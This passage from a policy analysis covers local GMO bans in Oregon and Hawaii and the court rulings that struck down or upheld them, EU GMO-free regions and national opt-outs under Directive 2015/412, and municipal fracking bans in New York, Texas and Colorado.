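By the spring of 2014, six seed companies (BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta) had given $455,000 to defeat the Jackson County ban. Buckley said this was more than eight times what any other county measure had ever received. The Center for Food Safety, which supported the ban and later defended it in court, put the opposition's final spending at almost $1 million.

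Jackson County's ordinance banned propagating or growing genetically engineered plants and let the county recover the cost of removing them. Before the ban took effect in June 2015, two farms that grew modified alfalfa sued in federal court. They argued mainly that it violated Oregon's Right to Farm Act. Most states have such laws, which protect farmers when neighbors or local governments treat ordinary farming as a nuisance. The farms also sought $4.2 million for having to destroy about 300 acres of alfalfa.

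Judge Mark Clarke upheld the ban on May 29, 2015, on two grounds, according to Earthrise Law Center's *Earthrise Wins One For Jackson County's Traditional Farmers*. First, the Right to Farm Act does not protect a practice that damages other farmers' commercial crops, and the county had passed its ban to prevent that damage, chiefly the spread of modified genes through pollen. Second, Clarke reasoned that the legislature must have meant to allow Jackson's ban because it had specifically exempted the ban in 2013. The claim for compensation remained pending, according to a commentary by the law firm Mintz (2015).

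Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Court Says County GMO Ban Consistent with Right to Farm Law* criticized the ruling for leaving problems unaddressed. It argued that, by the judge's logic, growers of modified crops could sue their conventional neighbors, whose farming now damaged the modified crops through the ordinance. That seems strained, since the county's law caused the growers' losses, not anything in a neighbor's field. Its better objection is that pollen from modified crops just over the county line could still reach Jackson's farms, which the ban could not prevent.

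The county did not enforce the ban while the compensation claim was pending, according to KLCC, a public radio station in Oregon. The parties settled in December 2015. The growers agreed not to appeal or plant any more modified crops, and the county let them keep the alfalfa already in the ground for up to eight years (Dubois, 2015, *Deal reached in lawsuit over Oregon county's GMO law*). Farmers can harvest alfalfa, a perennial, for at least five years before replacing it, so eight years gave the growers most or all of the value of what they had planted. The court approved the deal on December 22, and the growers dropped their demand for money (Ellixson, *Oregon's GMO Alfalfa Growers Settlement*), so the county avoided a trial that could have cost it millions.

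Jackson's ban therefore changed what some farmers grew, which no one can show for most of the California bans. But the change was small. The county had about 214,000 acres of farmland (Flynn 2015, *GMO Ban Off to Bumpy Start in Oregon's Jackson County*), so the disputed alfalfa covered roughly 0.14 percent of it. The county's 36 organic producers had sales of $3.36 million in 2012, less than the growers were demanding in compensation.

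#### Josephine's lawsuit

Robert and Shelley White, who had once grown modified sugar beets for the Swiss company Syngenta, wanted to plant modified beets in Josephine County. They sued in September 2015. Their lawyer was John DiLorenzo, the lobbyist who had reportedly drafted the state law they relied on.

In May 2016 Judge Pat Wolke of the county's circuit court ruled for the ban's challengers without a trial. The state had forbidden localities to legislate on the subject and the voters had done so, which made it "impossible to read the two enactments in harmony", he wrote, as quoted in Natural Resource Report's *Judge Overturns Josephine County GMO Ban* (2016). The organic farm Siskiyou Seeds and a nonprofit called Oregonians for Safe Farms and Families had joined the case to defend the ban, and they appealed. The Oregon Court of Appeals affirmed the ruling in September 2017, according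 to AgroPages' *USA* (2017).

Organizers in Benton and Lane counties tried to get around the state law with measures that declared a community's right to a local food system and banned modified crops as part of that right. They hoped courts would treat a claim of rights differently from an ordinary farm ordinance. In May 2015, 73 percent of Benton's voters rejected its measure, so the courts never had to rule on it. Benton is one of Oregon's larger farming counties and home to Oregon State University, a major center of agricultural research. As in California, bans did best where fewer people expected to use the technology.

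### Three Hawaiian ordinances

Hawaii already had a large genetically modified crop industry. The islands' climate lets companies grow several generations of a crop in a year, so they used Hawaii to test new varieties and produce seed for farmers elsewhere. Monsanto and Agrigenetics, a Dow subsidiary, owned or leased thousands of acres in Maui County alone. Hawaii also grew a modified papaya for its own use. It resists the ringspot virus, and many people credit it with saving the state's papaya growers.

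Opponents had spent years asking the state to act. Hawaii's legislators introduced 44 of the 134 agricultural biotechnology bills that Pew counted nationwide in 2005 and 2006, including proposals for ten-year moratoria on modified taro and coffee, but the legislature passed none of the moratoria. The counties then acted within about a year of each other.

| County | How it passed | Main rules | Trial court ruling |
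|---|---|---|---|
| Kauai | Council, over the mayor's veto, November 2013 | Notices, reports and buffer zones for heavy users of restricted pesticides; annual reports on modified crops | August 2014 |
| Hawaii County (the Big Island) | Council, December 2013 | Ban on growing or testing modified crops outdoors, with exceptions | November 2014 |
| Maui County | Ballot initiative, November 2014 | Ban on growing or testing modified organisms, with narrow exceptions | June 2015 |

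Kauai's Ordinance 960 regulated commercial farms that used more than five pounds or 15 gallons of any one restricted pesticide in a year, but it did not ban modified crops. Only certified applicators and people they supervise may spray restricted pesticides. The farms had to post warning signs, notify neighbors within 1,500 feet and beekeepers who asked, and publish weekly reports of what they had sprayed. They also had to leave buffer zones near places such as schools and waterways. The mayor agreed with most of these aims but vetoed the ordinance after the county's attorney advised that Kauai lacked the power to enact most of it. The council overrode the veto.

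Hawaii County's ban went further on crops, but there was less to stop there because the seed companies worked mainly on the other islands. It exempted the modified papaya that many Big Island farmers grew. Papaya, banana, flower and cattle producers sued anyway, along with the biotechnology industry's trade association.

The text of Maui's initiative described the ban as a temporary moratorium but set no end date. The county council could lift it only after a health and environmental study, a public hearing, a two-thirds vote and a finding that the change would bring significant benefits and no significant harm. The ban covered a single modified papaya tree in a backyard as well as Monsanto's fields. Each day counted as a separate violation, with fines of $10,000 for the first and up to $50,000 for the third and later ones, and violators could also be jailed for up to a year.

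Monsanto, Dow AgroSciences and Syngenta spent more than $6.9 million against the rules in the three counties, Mother Jones reported. Most of that was probably for Maui, the only one of the three to hold a public vote. The Maui measure passed by roughly a thousand votes but never took effect. Its supporters sued in state court on November 12, 2014, to have it declared valid, and the companies sued in federal court the next day to have it struck down. On November 17 the county, whose mayor and council had opposed the measure, agreed to a court order that stopped it from enforcing the measure.

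### The rulings of November 2016

On November 18, 2016, a single panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against the counties in all three cases. Judge Consuelo Callahan wrote the two published opinions.

Supporters of Maui's ban first had to show that they had standing to appeal. The county took no position on the appeal, and the companies argued that only a government may defend its own law. The sponsors of Oakland's nuclear-free measure had failed at a similar stage because they asked to join the case too late. Maui's supporters had joined early, and they established standing because individual members had personal interests at stake. Two were organic farmers who feared losing customers because of modified pollen and drifting pesticides, and one resident avoided swimming near Monsanto's fields.

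#### Federal law

In *Atay v. County of Maui* (2016), the Ninth Circuit's federal-law analysis distinguished modified crops that the US Department of Agriculture still regulated from those it had released from regulation. The Plant Protection Act of 2000 bars states and localities from regulating the movement of a plant in interstate commerce to control a plant pest if the department already has rules to contain that pest. The department treated nearly all modified plants as potential pests because scientists usually insert new genes with *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes plant disease. A company needed the department's permission to plant such a crop outdoors until the department had enough evidence from field trials and other tests to release it.

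Supporters of Maui's ban argued that the county was worried about contamination and pesticides, which are not the harms the federal rules address. The court held that a local law aimed at controlling the same plants fell under the Act whatever its purpose, because otherwise any county could avoid the Act by writing a different purpose into its findings. (An economic purpose had saved California's nuclear moratorium in 1983, but under a different statute.) The court also counted open-air planting as movement in interstate commerce, since the Act defines movement to include a plant's release into the environment and wind can carry seeds across state lines. Federal law therefore expressly displaced the bans on field trials in Maui and Hawaii counties.

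But the court held that the Act did not override local bans on crops that the department had released, which included most of the modified corn, soybeans and cotton that American farmers grow. The companies argued that a local ban undermined the Act's goal of easing trade in safe plants. Callahan replied that it would make little sense to let a county ban an ordinary crop that had never raised concern but not a modified one that federal regulators had once treated as a pest. Federal law also gave the department no power over the economic harm that released crops might cause through contamination, and the court saw no sign that Congress had meant to stop states from filling that gap.

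This part of the decision matters outside Hawaii because the court's rulings also bind federal judges in California and Oregon. Center for Food Safety's *U.S. Court of Appeals Says Local Governments Can Prohibit GE Crops* (2016) fairly describes the federal holding, though the group was on the losing side. The bans in Mendocino and Jackson are therefore well protected against federal challenges where commercial crops are concerned. They are probably unenforceable against federally permitted field trials, including trials of the modified grapevines that opponents of Mendocino's ban thought the county might one day want.

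#### State law

The court held that state law preempted the parts of the Hawaii bans that federal law did not. Hawaii had no seed preemption act like Oregon's, and no state statute or rule mentioned modified crops. But the court found that five chapters of state law on noxious weeds, seeds, plant quarantine and invasive species formed a comprehensive scheme on the same subject, which the legislature meant to be uniform and exclusive. These chapters let the state agriculture department restrict any plant that might harm farming or the environment. The department had never used that power against modified crops, but the court thought it was enough that the department could have done so.

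Its best precedent was a case in which Hawaii's supreme court struck down a county limit on the height of utility poles because a state agency supervised utilities in general, even though state law did not address pole heights. The court also noted that each county has a representative on the state agriculture board, which it took as evidence that the legislature wanted counties to have a voice in these decisions but not a separate power to make them.

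In *Hawai'i Papaya Industry Association v. County of Hawaii* (2016), the Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to the Big Island's ban.

Kauai had reason to expect a better result, because its ordinance regulated pesticides and the US Supreme Court had let the town of Casey, Wisconsin, do that in 1991. But in *Syngenta Seeds, Inc. v. County of Kauai* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found that Hawaii's pesticide law, unlike the federal one, left no room for local rules. The federal statute had no permit system for actual use, while Hawaii's law covered everything from experiments to disposal, licensed the people who sprayed, and stated a goal of uniformity. After the Casey decision, the state legislature had considered bills to override local pesticide rules but had not passed them. The court drew no conclusion from that.

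Kauai also cited a clause in Hawaii's constitution that requires the state and its subdivisions to protect natural resources. Pennsylvania's supreme court had used a comparable argument in 2013 to strike down a law that overrode local control of oil and gas drilling. The panel answered that Hawaii's counties have no inherent powers, so the clause could require them to use their existing authority but could not expand it.

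The Maui opinion's federal and state holdings are in tension. The court held that federal law did not preempt the ban on commercial crops, partly because preemption would have left contamination unregulated. Its reading of state law left the same gap, because the state had no rules on contamination and counties could no longer write their own. The court answered that the state could act whenever it chose. *Atay v. County of Maui* (2018), a comment in the Harvard Environmental Law Review, criticized the decision as part of a judicial trend it called the "powerless city paradigm". The criticism has some force, because a federal panel settled a new question of state law and declined requests to send it to Hawaii's supreme court.

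These cases show that counting express preemption laws understates the risk that state law will override a ban in other counties. Josephine County lost to an express preemption clause that anyone could read in advance, but Kauai's attorney had to predict how judges would interpret several hundred pages of general farm law, and did so correctly.

### Hawaii after the rulings

Eighteen months after the counties lost, the state adopted some of the pesticide rules Kauai had wanted. Act 45, which Governor David Ige signed in June 2018, made Hawaii the first state to ban chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that researchers had linked to harm in children's brain development. The ban began in 2019, with temporary permits available until the end of 2022. The act also required all users of restricted pesticides to report their use to the state each year, and it prohibited spraying them within 100 feet of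 a school during school hours.

The counties arguably deserve credit for the state law because its reporting and buffer zone requirements had been the core of Kauai's Ordinance 960. Gary Hooser, the Kauai councilman who introduced that ordinance, lost his seat in 2016 and led a group that lobbied for the state bill. The court rulings also helped indirectly. They held that only the state could regulate pesticides, which left campaigners with one government to lobby and meant the legislature could no longer justify leaving the matter to the counties.

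Other events also built support for a state ban on chlorpyrifos. In January 2016 workers at a Syngenta farm on Kauai went back into a field too soon after the company had sprayed it with the chemical, and ten of them went to hospital. In March 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency dropped its own plan to ban chlorpyrifos on food crops, which made a ban a national cause. Either event might have led to a state ban without any county ordinance, and Ordinance 960 had not banned any pesticide. It seems fair to give the county only a share of the credit for the chlorpyrifos ban, but to credit it with the act's reporting and buffer rules, which address complaints that Kauai's council had already turned into law. The state required only annual reports, where Kauai had demanded weekly ones, and its 100-foot buffer matched voluntary guidelines that the Kauai companies had accepted in late 2013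 while the council was acting on its bill.

The decline of Hawaii's seed industry is harder to attribute to the counties. The state's seed crop, nearly all of it corn, was worth around $240 million a year at its peak and roughly half that by 2017. That year Syngenta sold its Hawaiian operations to Hartung Brothers, a Wisconsin company that continued growing seed there under contract. The companies had, however, faced years of lawsuits, hostile campaigns and the possibility that a county might close their fields, any of which could have discouraged new investment.

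But the peak came in the 2011–12 season, more than a year before Kauai's council voted, and judges blocked the main restrictions on Kauai and Maui before they took effect. Corn prices fell steeply after 2012, which reduced what farmers would spend on seed. The big seed companies were also merging, and merged companies need fewer research farms. Syngenta's sale included land on Oahu, which had no such ordinance. If the ordinances had driven the decline, companies should have moved their fields from Kauai and Maui to Oahu, but Syngenta left Kauai and Oahu at the same time.

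## GMO-free regions in Europe

Upper Austria, one of Austria's nine provinces, drafted a ban on genetically modified crops in 2002, before any American county had passed one. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), refused to allow it, and the EU's courts upheld the refusal. In 2015 the EU gave its member countries the right to forbid such crops without showing that they were dangerous, and 19 countries used that right within six months. Hardly any of their farmers were growing modified crops, so this had little effect on what was planted.

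### Upper Austria's draft law

The EU approves genetically modified crops for all member states at once, after scientists assess each crop's risks. A country may then keep an approved crop out only on conditions set by EU law. Under the safeguard clause, for example, a government can suspend a single crop if new information points to a risk to health or the environment.

Upper Austria drafted a broader ban, which would have forbidden farmers for three years to grow any genetically modified crop, including those the EU had approved, or to breed modified animals. The draft act would have tolerated accidental traces of up to 0.1 percent in ordinary seed and compensated people who lost money because modified organisms turned up in conventional products. The province had considered the safeguard clause but thought it impractical to repeat the procedure after every new approval, according to the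 European Commission's *Commission Decision of 2 September 2003* (2003). RFE/RL (2003) reported that the act would have created the EU's first legally binding GM-free farming zone.

Upper Austria relied on a study it had commissioned from Werner Müller. About 7 percent of the province's farmers were organic, and they worked land all over the province. Müller concluded that a four-kilometer buffer around their crops would leave hardly any room for genetically modified ones, so only a province-wide ban could protect the organic crops.

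Because the act departed from EU law, Austria's national government had to ask the Commission for permission. Article 95(5) of the European Community treaty allowed a new exception only on four conditions:

- the country had new scientific evidence;
- the evidence concerned the protection of the environment or the workplace;
- the problem was specific to that country;
- the problem arose after the EU adopted the common rules, in this case in March 2001.

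The country had to prove all four conditions. The treaty referred to a problem specific to the member state, but in practice the Commission and the courts looked for one in Upper Austria. The Commission normally had six months to answer, and a request it didn't answer in time counted as approved. It rejected the request on September 2, 2003, less than two weeks before the deadline.

The Commission had sent Müller's study to the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on food risks, which found no new evidence to justify a general ban. Most of the study's sources were older than the 2001 rules. The authority found no sign that the province had unusual ecosystems, and the Commission pointed out that every member country has small farms.

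Upper Austria's main concern was coexistence, which means growing modified, conventional and organic crops near one another without mixing them. The Commission classed this as an economic problem, which Article 95(5) of the EC Treaty did not cover. California's nuclear moratorium, by contrast, had been upheld because its purpose was economic.

#### The courts

Upper Austria and the Austrian government both sued. In *Land Oberoesterreich v Commission* (2005), the EU's Court of First Instance accepted that the province could bring its own case, because the draft act fell within its powers under Austria's constitution. The province still lost because it had not shown a specific problem, one of the conditions that all had to be met. At the hearing, neither the province nor the national government could say whether anyone had ever recorded genetically modified organisms in Upper Austria. The province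 said it had acted out of fear because member states were about to end an informal 1999 agreement not to approve new modified crops, but the judges found this too general.

On appeal, Austria relied on the precautionary principle, which lets governments act against a serious risk before scientists have fully established it. In May 2007, Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston advised the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, that precaution alone could not justify a blanket ban when Austria had identified neither a flaw in the scientific review nor new proof of risk (Agence Europe's *Precautionary principle does not prevail in every case dealing with environment* (2007)). The court dismissed the appeal on September 13, 2007 (UNEP 2007).

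The refusal was probably correct under the treaty, which was designed to keep exceptions rare. But the test suited a place that had already suffered damage, and Upper Austria wanted to prevent it. A province without modified crops could hardly produce local evidence that they cause harm. By the time it had such evidence, modified crops might already be contaminating its organic farms, which the law was meant to prevent.

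### The network of regions

Other Austrian provinces copied Upper Austria's act, according to CIPRA's *No GMO-free zone in Upper Austria says EU* (2003). On September 23, 2003, three weeks after the Commission refused to approve that act, Austria asked it to approve a similar ban for Salzburg (Times Higher Education's *Austria notifies Commission of Salzburg's draft legislation forbidding genetic engineering* (2003)).

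The regions also organized across borders. In April 2004, twelve self-declared GMO-free regions held a conference in Linz, the capital of Upper Austria (Assembly of European Regions, *The European Regions say NO to Genetically Modified Organisms*, 2004). Twenty regions signed a charter in Florence on February 4, 2005. The USDA Foreign Agricultural Service's *Twenty EU regions defend right to ban biotech production* (2005) described the charter as a possible change of strategy after the 2003 refusal, because its organizers planned to work within existing EU law. The network later grew to 64 regions, according to *Participation in European and international associations and networks*, published by one of its members, Italy's Emilia-Romagna Region.

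The Florence charter dealt mainly with coexistence. Its signatories promised to promote GMO-free seed, favor research confined to authorized sites, and seek international agreements to guarantee supplies of GMO-free raw materials. They also discussed penalties for environmental damage and a tax on farmers to cover the regions' costs (GRAIN's *GMO-free European regions network set up in Florence* (2005)). In May 2005, regions demanded "power-sharing" in decisions about modified crops (Assembly of European Regions' *Europe's Regions demand "power-sharing" over GMO crop decision* (2005)).

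Some of the network's work needed no change in the law, since a region could support the market for non-GM products without banning any crop. GMWatch's 2010 *Declaration of GM-free regions network* welcomed a Brazilian producers' group that coordinated the supply of non-GM soybeans, a major animal feed. It also reported that more than 700,000 farmers supplied certified non-GM food.

By October 2005, 164 regions and 4,500 smaller local authorities had declared themselves GMO-free, according to Friends of the Earth Europe's *European Court overrules ban on GM crops* (2005). After the European Court's judgment that month, none of them could lawfully impose a blanket ban on approved GM crops. In response, the group called for a new EU law that would let regions impose such bans.

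### How countries got the right to ban

National governments had more success than provinces in breaking the rules. Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg had restricted particular modified crops, and in June 2005 the Commission asked the Council, where national ministers vote on EU law, to lift the restrictions. The ministers rejected all eight proposals. Stavros Dimas, the environment commissioner, complained that the Commission had a legal obligation to see that countries applied the rules (Times Higher Education's *GMOs*). The Commission could stop a province with a letter, but it needed votes from national governments to stop one of them.

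In September 2009, European Commission president José Manuel Barroso proposed keeping the EU's scientific approval system while leaving countries free to decide whether to grow GM crops (European Commission, 2014). The Commission put forward a bill in 2010. Parliament gave its position in July 2011, but the Council took three more years to agree on its own. EuropaBio, the biotechnology industry's trade group, objected to letting countries opt out after a crop had been approved. It argued that companies could already limit an application to particular countries and were prepared to concentrate on markets where governments and farmers wanted the technology (EuropaBio, 2014).

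The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gives national governments two ways to keep a crop that the EU considers safe from being grown in their territory.

The easier way is for a government to ask that all or part of its country be excluded from the crop's approval. It has to ask while the EU is considering the approval or its renewal, but it doesn't need to give a reason. The Commission forwards the request to the company, and the exclusion applies unless the company objects within 30 days. Governments could make the request between April 2 and October 3, 2015, for crops that were already approved or had pending applications.

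If the company objects, or the government made no request, the government can pass its own ban but must justify it. Under the directive, the reasons can include land use, town planning, farm policy, economic and social effects, and keeping modified material out of other products. They must not conflict with the EU's risk assessment. The government has to send its draft to the Commission and wait 75 days, but it does not have to follow the Commission's comments.

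Neither method lets a country stop the import or sale of approved products. Humboldt County's ban similarly let dairies keep buying genetically modified feed.

#### Regions and national governments

The directive allows almost exactly the argument that had failed in 2003. Its preamble lets a country cite "the high cost, impracticability or impossibility" of coexistence measures. It also describes farming modified crops as an issue with "strong national, regional and local dimensions". The preamble mentions countries that had sought exceptions on the basis of new scientific evidence, as Austria had done for Upper Austria.

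The preamble gives more attention to national governments, though. It mentions their use of safeguard and emergency measures and the difficulty of reaching any decision on cultivation while they objected. Barroso's guidelines referred to the diversity of 27 member states, not of regions. The regions had asked for a share in the decisions, but the directive gave the power to national governments, which may use it for part of their territory. Upper Austria would still have needed the Austrian government's consent to ban the crops.

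The votes in the Council therefore explain the directive better. The regions had a smaller influence, as New Zealand's nuclear-free councils did. The regions' main contribution was to make coexistence a reason that governments could use.

### Who opted out

Nineteen of the EU's 28 members asked for a ban on growing MON 810, a corn that Monsanto had modified to produce an insecticide against corn borers. Seventeen asked for the ban to cover their whole territory. Belgium asked only for Wallonia, its French-speaking region, and the United Kingdom only for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so farmers in England could still plant it. Monsanto did not object to any request, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016), and none of the 19 governments had to defend its reasons.

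Wallonia, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are the clearest cases of regions using the new right to ban GMO cultivation, each through its national government. The bans in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have outlasted the UK's membership of the EU because the UK kept them in domestic law. Upper Austria got its ban as part of Austria's request of September 18, 2015, just over 12 years after the Commission had refused to allow one there.

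### What changed in the fields

By 2003 the EU had approved three kinds of modified corn, three of oilseed rape, one chicory and two carnations for cultivation. According to Guerrero's *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025), the only modified crop now approved for cultivation is MON 810, which farmers have grown in Spain since 1998. Monsanto applied to renew that approval in 2007, and in 2016 the EU had still not decided, so the approval remained in force under an automatic extension.

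Spain planted an estimated 116,307 hectares of MON 810 corn in 2012, according to the Spanish government (MITECO, *Estimación de la superficie total de variedades OMG cultivadas en España*, 2012). In 2013 it planted 138,543 hectares, nearly a third of the country's corn (ISAAA, *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%*, 2013). Spain and Portugal together planted more than 90 percent of the EU's MON 810 that year (ISAAA, *Report Shows Spain Continues Expansion of GE Corn Plantings*, 2013). Neither country opted out of GMO cultivation in 2015.

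Spain and Portugal have been the only EU countries growing modified corn since 2017 (Noisette, 2020, *Union européenne*). In 2024 Spain had 69,411 hectares and Portugal 906, according to Anses, the French food safety agency. Spain's area halved in 11 years without a ban, though it varies a great deal from year to year. The EU total rose by about 22,000 hectares between 2023 and 2024, more than farmers outside Spain and Portugal could have planted in 2013.

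Romania decided not to opt out, but its farmers have planted no modified crops since 2015. *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025), a US Department of Agriculture report on the country, attributes this to strict tracing requirements, coexistence rules and difficulty selling the harvest. These obstacles would probably have deterred most farmers in the 19 countries that opted out too.

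The opt-outs therefore changed very little about what farmers grew. European opposition probably had more effect on companies, and that effect came earlier. In 2013, two years before the directive, Monsanto announced that it would not seek approval to grow new modified crops in the EU, which it called "effectively a conventional seed market". Regional declarations and national bans presumably contributed to that judgment, along with consumers' attitudes and slow approvals, but nobody has measured their share. Monsanto had little business to protect in the countries that opted out, which also explains why it let all 19 requests through.

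### Italy's farmer and the Court of Justice

The bans stopped a few farmers who wanted to grow the crop. Giorgio Fidenato, an Italian farmer, planted MON 810 in 2014 in defiance of an emergency decree that Italy had adopted in 2013. In the resulting 2017 judgment, reported by EUbusiness, the Court of Justice held that precaution alone did not justify emergency measures against an approved crop, and that a government could take them only if the crop evidently posed a serious risk.

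Italy had opted out by the time Fidenato's next case reached the court. Italian authorities had ordered him to destroy his corn and fined him a total of €50,000, and he argued that the opt-out procedure itself was unlawful. On February 5, 2026, the court upheld the procedure (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified* (2026)). The judges reasoned that the ban did not restrict the free movement of goods, because companies could still import products containing the corn and consumers could still buy them. They also found that it did not discriminate between farmers in different countries. Italy could ban the corn without giving a reason because Monsanto had not objected. Its earlier ban, based on a feared risk, had failed in 2017.

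Geraci, in *The Regionalisation of the EU Single Food Market*, describes the change as a move away from a "science-centric" model and reads the judgment as recognizing a right to ban crops for compelling political, social or economic reasons. That reading goes a little further than the case required, because the court relied on Monsanto's silence and did not have to decide whether any particular reason was good enough. A company that objected to a ban on a more valuable crop could still test the directive's list of reasons, and the 2026 judgment would be only limited help to the government defending the ban.

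### Gene-edited plants

EU countries will soon lose the right to ban the cultivation of many newer plants. On June 17, 2026, the EU adopted a regulation on plants made by two "new genomic techniques". Targeted mutagenesis changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place, and cisgenesis adds genetic material from a plant it could crossbreed with. The regulation applies from July 17, 2028, and until then these plants remain under the ordinary GMO rules, according to the European Commission.

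The regulation treats plants differently depending on how much breeders have changed them, as Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories* sets out:

| | Category 1 (NGT-1) | Category 2 (NGT-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic change | Limited, and possible through conventional breeding | More extensive or complex |
| Before sale | Check that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and approval |
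| Labels | On seed and other planting material | Full GMO labeling and tracing |
| National opt-out | No | Yes |

Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides cannot qualify for category 1, a limit the European Parliament insisted on. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*.

Inf'OGM (2026), a French publication critical of the technology, expects the vast majority of the new plants to be exempt from the GMO rules. The regions' network had demanded risk assessment, tracing and labeling for plants made by the new techniques, organic-market.info reported. If Inf'OGM is right, the regions have mostly failed to get this. Upper Austria's organic farmers could end up next to fields of edited crops that neither the province nor Austria may ban. Mendocino's organic growers are probably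 in the same position, despite the county's ban. The 2015 opt-outs still apply to MON 810, which the new regulation does not cover because it contains a bacterial gene.

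## Local fracking bans in New York, Texas and Colorado

Fracking, short for hydraulic fracturing, pumps fluid into a well to crack the surrounding rock. Sand in the fluid holds the cracks open so that oil and gas can flow out.

A fracking ban is a harder test of local power than most bans on weapons work or genetically modified crops, because a gas deposit can't be moved. Oakland's weapons contractors could have rented offices in another city, and Jackson County's alfalfa growers could plant ordinary alfalfa. If a town forbids the only economical way to extract the gas beneath it, the owners lose most of the gas's value and the state loses production that drilling in a neighboring town cannot replace.

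### New York's zoning bans

Dryden, a rural town in central New York, lies above the Marcellus Shale, a gas-bearing rock formation that runs under several states. Almost no drilling had taken place there when the predecessors of Norse Energy began leasing land from residents in 2006. In August 2011 the town board voted unanimously to amend its zoning ordinance to ban all exploration, extraction and storage of oil and gas. Norse sued a month later. Middlefield, a farming and tourist town that includes part of Cooperstown, adopted a similar rule the same year, and a company with two gas leases there also sued.

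The text of New York's oil and gas statute seemed to support the companies. It overrode all local laws "relating to the regulation of the oil, gas and solution mining industries", except for local control over roads and property taxes. The companies argued that the state could not have a uniform energy policy if each of its 932 towns could opt out.

In June 2014 the state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, ruled 5 to 2 for the towns in *Matter of Wallach v Town of Dryden*. It distinguished rules about how a company drills from rules about where it drills. The court had decided in 1987 that a very similar clause in the state's mining law displaced local rules about mining operations but not local zoning. In 1996 it had gone further and let a town exclude mining from all its districts. The judges saw no reason to read the oil and gas clause differently, and they would not override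 local zoning without a "clear expression" that the legislature intended to do so.

The companies' best argument was that the exception for local power over roads and taxes would be unnecessary if the statute displaced only rules about drilling operations, since roads and taxes are not drilling operations. The court answered that the exception still had a purpose, because taxes based on a well's output and limits on truck traffic affect how a company operates. It also pointed to other New York statutes, such as the one on hazardous waste sites, that explicitly mention zoning when they override it.

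Judge Eugene Pigott, in dissent, thought the towns were regulating an industry "under the pretext of zoning". Their ordinances singled out oil and gas and went into detail about storing drilling equipment. He had a point, since a total ban controls an industry more completely than any rule about noise or truck routes. But the 1996 decision had already accepted a total ban on mining, and the majority stressed that the legislature could override its ruling at any time.

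The ruling affected no working wells in either town. No drilling was about to start, either, because New York already had a statewide moratorium on high-volume fracking in horizontal wells while it studied the environmental effects. Norse had gone bankrupt before the decision, and its trustee carried on the appeal.

In December 2014, six months after the ruling, Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced that it would ban high-volume fracking across the state, and the legislature wrote a ban into law in 2020. The town bans cannot explain the state's original pause, which came first, but they may have made the permanent ban easier to adopt. After the ruling, a driller could not have used a state permit in any town that had zoned drilling out, so a statewide ban meant giving up less gas than it would have a year earlier.

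### Denton and House Bill 40

Denton, a university city north of Dallas, already had gas wells inside its limits when its voters approved a fracking ban in November 2014. The ban was in force for about six months at most.

The Texas Legislature answered with House Bill 40, which passed the House by 125 to 20 and the Senate by 24 to 7. It took effect on May 18, 2015, according to LegiScan's *TX HB40* (2015). The law gives the state exclusive jurisdiction over oil and gas operations, a term that expressly includes fracking. A city may still enforce a local rule if it passes all four parts of a test:

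- it regulates only activity at or above the surface, such as traffic, noise, lights, emergency response or reasonable distances between wells and buildings;
- it is "commercially reasonable";
- it does not effectively prohibit an oil and gas operation by a reasonably prudent operator;
- no other state or federal law displaces it.

The requirement that local rules be commercially reasonable favors the industry more than its name suggests. A rule meets it only if a prudent company could still "fully, effectively, and economically" exploit the oil and gas. A city therefore cannot defend a rule by showing that its benefits to residents outweigh a serious loss of production. However, courts presume that a rule is reasonable if it has been in force for at least five years and drilling has continued under it.

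Denton's ban failed the test because it prohibited a process that happens underground. The exceptions cover only cities, so they did nothing for Texas counties, which have little power over private land. The Railroad Commission of Texas says in *House Bill 40* that it has no authority to enforce the law, although it regulates the state's oil and gas industry. A company that objects to a city's noise or distance rule would normally have to sue the city.

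The legislature also declared that existing Texas statutes had already implicitly displaced local rules. It may have been right, but House Bill 40 made a court ruling on this unnecessary. The law applied to every city in the state. Companies could legally frack in Denton again from the day it took effect, so the ban delayed their work at most.

### Longmont and Fort Collins

In July 2012 the city council of Longmont, north of Denver, adopted rules that generally kept new drilling sites out of residential areas, required groundwater monitoring and made companies tell emergency workers which chemicals they used. In November voters amended the city charter to ban fracking and the disposal of its waste. The state and the industry went to court over both measures, with different results.

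The Longmont council's rules survived a lawsuit by the state and the industry. In August 2014 Governor John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, asked the state's oil and gas commission to drop its suit as part of a wider political compromise, according to the City of Longmont's *Longmont Succeeds in Critical Oil and Gas Case*. That month Jared Polis, then a Democratic congressman, withdrew two statewide ballot measures, AlterNet's *Judge Overturns Colorado City's Five-Year Fracking Ban* (2014) reported. One would have kept wells 2,000 feet from places such as schools and hospitals, and the other would have let local environmental laws override state ones. The state and the industry dropped the case in October and promised never to challenge the rules again, according to the City of Longmont's *Colorado Supreme Court Overturns Longmont's Fracking Restrictions*. The threat of a statewide vote probably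 did more to protect Longmont's rules than any legal argument could have.

A district judge ruled against the voters' ban in July 2014 but let it stay in force during the appeal. The ban so lasted about three and a half years, until the Colorado Supreme Court struck it down on May 2, 2016, in *City of Longmont v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass'n* (2016).

Colorado's constitution gives home-rule cities like Longmont unusual protection, because in purely local matters a city's law overrides a conflicting state law. The court therefore had to decide first whether fracking was a local matter. It noted that pools of oil and gas can extend beyond city limits, so a ban inside the city could push production to the parts of a pool outside it, raise costs and reduce owners' royalties. If other cities copied Longmont, the result could be a statewide ban that the state had never adopted. Cities, however, had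 long controlled land use. The court concluded that fracking was a matter of mixed state and local concern, in which state law overrides conflicting local law.

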